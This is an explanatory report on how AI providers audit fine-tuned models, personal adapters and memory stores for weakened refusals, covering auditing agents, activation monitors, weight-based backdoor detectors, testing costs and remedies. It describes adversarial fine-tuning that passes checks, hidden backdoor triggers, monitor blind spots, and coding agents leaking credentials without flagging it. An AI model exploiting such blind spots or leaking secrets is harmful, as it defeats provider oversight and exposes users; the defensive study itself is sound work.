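When a fine-tuning job ends, OpenAI has the IDs of the training file and the customer's organization, the start and finish times, the number of training tokens and the settings. It also keeps a complete copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from each of the last three passes through the data, with its loss and accuracy. These measure how well the model learned the customer's examples, but not whether the examples were harmful. Customers can use the checkpoints just like the final model, so a provider has to test them too.

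The job record also names the starting model, which matters because customers can fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. To see the total change, the provider should compare the new model with the original base model, not just the previous version.

OpenAI keeps fine-tuning jobs and training files until the customer deletes them. By default, it also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. The logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. An investigator therefore usually has about a month to compare the customer's training data with their later prompts.

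ChatGPT's memory is harder to reconstruct. OpenAI continually updates its picture of each user, and the summary that users can read omits some details. Some plans include a version history for saved memories, but an investigator trying to explain a past answer needs to know which memories the model received with that request. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) recommends showing users which entries the system retrieves in each interaction and regularly scanning the stored entries. The provider would also need a log of retrieved entries to rerun an old request under the same conditions. A provider that trained personal adapters would also have to record ratings, edits and every version of each adapter.

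Intent is also harder to judge from personalization data than from a fine-tuning file. A training file full of compliant answers to harmful requests has few innocent explanations. But a stored memory that the user is a nurse is probably true, and a user who repeatedly gives refusals bad ratings may be asking harmless questions that the model keeps declining.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

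A provider can hand the records and the model to an AI agent and ask it to investigate. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could use these tools, in any order:

- read individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole training file
- send the same request to the original and the fine-tuned model
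- run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- run a version of that benchmark tailored to what it had noticed in the training data
- write and run short programs

Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10, and a score at or above a chosen threshold counted as an alarm. Egler and colleagues tested the method on 13 fine-tuned OpenAI models, eight made with known attacks and five with benign data. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools. All eight attacks had got past the existing checks. Some of the resulting models behaved normally on standard tests and harmfully only under particular conditions.

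The table shows the share of audits of attack models that raised an alarm, with the threshold set to allow a given rate of false alarms on the benign models.

| Tools | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and model queries | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with ten audits and a final review | 50.7% | 55.8% |
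| Training data, queries and tailored benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with file summaries and programs | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark alone missed about four in five attacks. The auditing agent did much better when it could read the training data, guess what the customer was trying to do, and test that guess on the model. With the full set of tools, it caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits.

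These rates are less precise than they look. Each set of tools was tested in 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm, and one high score can greatly change the detection rate. When the agent had every tool in the last row except programs, it detected 4.2% of attacks at 1% false alarms but 59.5% at 5%. Newer models would probably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, but Egler and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt to the auditor. Their own attempts to distract it failed.

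The agent had the most trouble with benign data that slightly weakens refusals. One benign model, trained on Kashmiri, a language with relatively little training text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very coherent or useful. A high score for such a model counted as a false alarm in the study, even though the agent had noticed a real problem. A provider might do better to ask for two scores, one for how unsafe the model is and one for how likely it is that the customer intended this. The provider could use the first to decide whether to release the model and the second to decide whether to investigate the account.

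An audit by the agent that could only read the training data and query the model took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs in the study. That agent detected 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the more successful versions cost more. Even a $1 audit would be a substantial expense for a small job that costs the customer $1.50 to $3.75.

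An alarm, like a rejected file, shouldn't lead to automatic action against a customer. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, about 95% of the customers flagged by the best version of the agent would be honest, so a person or a second, more thorough audit should check each case.

### Auditing an adapter or a memory store

Most of the agent's tools would also work on a personalized model.

| Tool | Per-user adapter | Stored memories |
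|---|---|---|
| Reading or summarizing the data | Works if the provider keeps the training history | Works on saved entries, but other sources are scattered |
| Comparing the model before and after | Run it with and without the adapter | Run it with and without the memories |
| Standard benchmark | Works | Works if each request goes through the memory system |
| Tailored benchmark | Base it on the user's history | Base it on the user's memories |

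Before-and-after comparison carries over most easily. Guo and colleagues used it throughout PS-Bench and also wrote requests tailored to each persona. In a separate test with one persona, adding memory raised the harmful-response rate on a standard set of requests from 1.4% to 5.8%. A provider that saw only the 5.8% might have found it acceptable, without knowing that memory had roughly quadrupled the rate.

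The tests must not change what they measure. If a provider sent hundreds of harmful requests through a live account, the memory system might record them as part of the user's history. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by testing read-only copies of the memory.

Reading the data raises a privacy problem. A fine-tuning customer knowingly submits a file for training, whereas a memory store may describe someone's health, relationships and money worries. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents an audit method that needs neither the training data nor the weights. It compares the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, and its first stage needs only the five most likely tokens at each position. The auditor's list of candidate tasks must include the one the attacker targeted, so the method could miss a problem in an area nobody thought to test.

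Counting harmful answers can also miss slight damage. *CANARY* (2026) presents a method for detecting harmful training data at contamination rates far below those that classifiers of a model's outputs can detect, although it used only synthetic medical advice as data.

Monitors that read a model's internal states may stop working properly once the provider adds an adapter. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning usually preserves the signal such a monitor detects but moves it, so a monitor built for the original model loses accuracy. Retraining the monitor on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Monitors that distinguish refusal from compliance remained comparatively accurate after safety training, while those for private information degraded most when the training concerned privacy. A provider with millions of personal adapters could hardly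 retrain a monitor for each one. Stored memories don't cause this problem because they leave the weights unchanged.

The provider can also inspect retrieved memories before the model answers, a check that has no equivalent in fine-tuning. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. In two simulated offices, it caught 97.0% and 98.4% of the violations that memory caused. Judging from its other published scores, only about half of its warnings were correct in one office and about 40% in the other. That many false warnings would be acceptable if the system only left out the suspicious memories, but not if it suspended the user. The monitor looked for problems such as leaks and unauthorized promises, so a provider would need to adapt it to look for memories that excuse harmful requests.

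### What it would cost to test everyone

Suppose, as an illustration, that a provider tests each model with 300 harmful requests, and that each request and its answer total 500 tokens. Testing then takes 150,000 tokens per model.

| | 10,000 fine-tuning jobs | 100 million personalized users |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one round of tests | 1.5 billion | 15 trillion |
| Cost at $1 per million tokens | $1,500 | $15 million |
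| Cost of one $1 audit each | $10,000 | $100 million |

Grading the answers would add to the figures in the first two rows. A fine-tuned model also stays the same after training, so the provider can test it once, while a personalized model may change every day. Weekly tests for 100 million users would cost $780 million a year at the same token price.

Three hundred requests are enough to detect a large rise in the rate of harmful answers, but not a small one. A rise from 1.4% to 5.8%, as in the persona test, would mean about 17 harmful answers instead of 4, which is unlikely to be chance. A rise from 1% to 2% would mean 6 instead of 3, which could easily be chance.

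A shorter first test would save most of the money. Suppose the provider sends every user's model 20 requests and gives the full test only to those with at least three harmful answers. A model that answers 50% of harmful requests would almost certainly get the full test, while one that answers 1% would get it about one time in 1,000. The first stage would take 1 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and the second would add very little. This plan would often miss moderate refusal loss, since a model that answers 10% of harmful requests would get the full test only about a third of the time.

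### Testing a sample, or only after a large change

Testing a random sample of users is good for finding faults in the product but not for finding individual users. If an update to the memory system had weakened refusals for 5% of users, a sample of a few hundred would reveal it. But suppose that one user in 100,000 has removed most of their model's refusals, which makes 1,000 people out of 100 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the provider would need to test about 300,000 users. This would take 45 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the tokens needed to test everybody, but the sample would contain only about three of the 1,000.

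The provider could instead test a user's model whenever it has changed a lot. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) found that the size of the change in an adapter's weights, the obvious measure, can mislead. Paul made 38 adapters for a small Llama model, including some trained to prefer harmful answers and others trained with identical settings to prefer unhelpful ones. Size reflected how long the training had lasted but couldn't separate these two groups, even though the first answered 26.6% of harmful requests on average and the second 15.3%, compared with 11.2% for ordinary adapters. More training toward harmful answers did more damage, up to a point, so a size limit would still help with an adapter being trained that way.

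The shape and direction of the weight changes separated the groups perfectly, though the test set had only a few adapters of each kind. The detector failed on adapters made by a different method, giving every one of them a lower risk score than any adapter made by the method it was trained on. The adapters made by the different method barely produced coherent text, so they were a poor imitation of a real attack, but the result still shows that a detector may not work on a method missing from its training data.

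Such detectors are attractive because they don't have to run the model at all. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, looked for hidden triggers, inputs that make an otherwise normal model misbehave. A LoRA update $BA$ of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. A hidden trigger tends to concentrate the update in one direction and so raises

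$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The detector computes this and four other statistics for each of four weight matrices in one layer, 20 numbers in all. On three model families, it correctly classified all 50 benign and all 50 poisoned test adapters.

A provider could use this kind of detector as a first pass, but not as proof of safety. It looks for hidden triggers rather than general refusal loss, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade it. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but the true false alarm rate could still be almost 6%, which could mean nearly six million false alarms among 100 million users.

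For stored memories, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring drift as the distance between vectors that represent the current memory and a reference record. A provider could adapt this by retesting a user when

$$d(M_{\mathrm{now}}, M_{\mathrm{tested}}) > \tau$$

where $M_{\mathrm{tested}}$ is the memory at the last test and $\tau$ is a limit. Comparing with the last test and not with the day before would let small changes add up until they trigger a new one.

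However, the size of a change in the text doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. In PS-Bench, just three retrieved memories were enough to raise harmful-response rates. Irrelevant text can matter too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents 20 tasks that risked exposing passwords or other credentials, and filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work. Violations increased with the amount of text in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none of the agents ever flagged the problem. GPT-5.4 reached a violation rate of 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, so a provider can't assume that a test of the model covers every product built on it.

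One sensible policy would therefore be to retest accounts whose memory or weights have changed a lot since the last test, accounts whose conversations have started to set off content filters, and a small random sample of the rest.

### Where the provider's view ends

Some limits on what a provider sees come from its promises to customers. Microsoft tests each fine-tuned model before deployment but logs only whether the model is deployable. It can't later use that log to tell whether a model barely passed or whether a customer's successive models are getting worse.

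Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for signs of recurring misuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and responses for review. AI systems review the sample first, and authorized employees can see only content that the AI has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. Customers approved for modified monitoring are exempt from human review and from having their prompts and responses stored for abuse monitoring, though automated review may continue.

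The company that developed the model may see even less. Microsoft doesn't share Azure customers' prompts, responses or training data with OpenAI, so OpenAI depends on Microsoft to notice any misuse when someone fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on Azure.

OpenAI lets approved customers of its own service keep their content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Fine-tuning jobs and files don't qualify for its strictest option, Zero Data Retention, but ordinary chat requests do. OpenAI could therefore hold a customer's training file and have no record of what the customer later asked the model. It can run automated safety checks for some of these customers without keeping their content. It can also withdraw the exemption for particular models to investigate severe risks, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which could alert someone under investigation.

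When a company builds a personalized product on OpenAI's models and runs its own memory system, OpenAI sees only the memories sent with each request. The company can attach an anonymous identifier to its requests, which helps OpenAI link those from the same person. OpenAI recommends making the identifier from a scrambled username or email address so that it doesn't learn who the person is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the company can send a session ID instead, but this may not link one visit to the next.

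Training on the user's own device can leave the developer with no data, adapter or conversation to inspect. Apple's *Model Personalization* describes tools that let an app update a model on the device as new data comes in, with coffee recommendations as the example. Tan and colleagues point out that Profile-to-PEFT, which generates a personal adapter from a profile, could run locally without sending the user's data to a server. This improves privacy, but if the model also runs on the device, the developer loses the server-side filters that would otherwise check its answers. As a compromise, the device could run a fixed set of safety tests and report only the result, keeping the user's data local. The developer would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the tests.

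### Reversing the change

Once a provider finds a problem, it can undo the change to the model, restrict the account, or both. Undoing the change is quick on every hosted route, but it may not remove the cause.

| Changed part | What the provider removes | What could bring the change back |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | The model and its checkpoints | The customer's own copy of the training file |
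| Stored memories | The memories and their sources | Old chats, files or connected apps |
| Per-user adapter | The adapter | New training on the same history or profile |

Deleting a fine-tuned model is the cleanest fix, because each model has an ID and the provider can find any later models the customer trained from it. But a customer who still has access can run the job again for a few dollars, so deletion works best if the provider also blocks the training file or suspends the customer's access to fine-tuning.

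Clearing a memory takes more care. In ChatGPT, a saved memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. If the user turns memory off and then on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists checking after deletion as one of the field's main gaps and warns that bad content can spread and be hard to remove. A provider can at least run the same harmful requests before and after a reset, and keep looking for other sources if the harmful-response rate doesn't return to normal.

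A provider can detach a personal adapter immediately and return the user to the shared model. It then has to exclude the data that caused the problem, or the next round of training may produce a similar adapter. With Profile-to-PEFT, deleting the adapter does almost nothing unless the provider also corrects the profile, because the system would generate the adapter again.

Investigators should save the evidence before anyone deletes it. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, and may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. A provider that discovers a problem after two months may have the user's current memory but not the conversations that shaped it.

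A developer can act against the person's account instead of the model, and can do so gradually. Microsoft may limit or suspend a customer's access after severe or repeated abuse, and may ask a customer with modified monitoring to accept human review to reduce the risk of abuse. OpenAI's milder first step is to delay answers.

A provider needs stronger evidence for actions that would harm the user more if taken by mistake. Detaching an adapter or leaving a few memories out of the input merely inconveniences an honest user, so a provider can do it after a single failed test. Deleting a company's fine-tuned model may break a product that depends on it, and closing a personal account may erase years of someone's conversations. Those steps should require human review and a chance to appeal.
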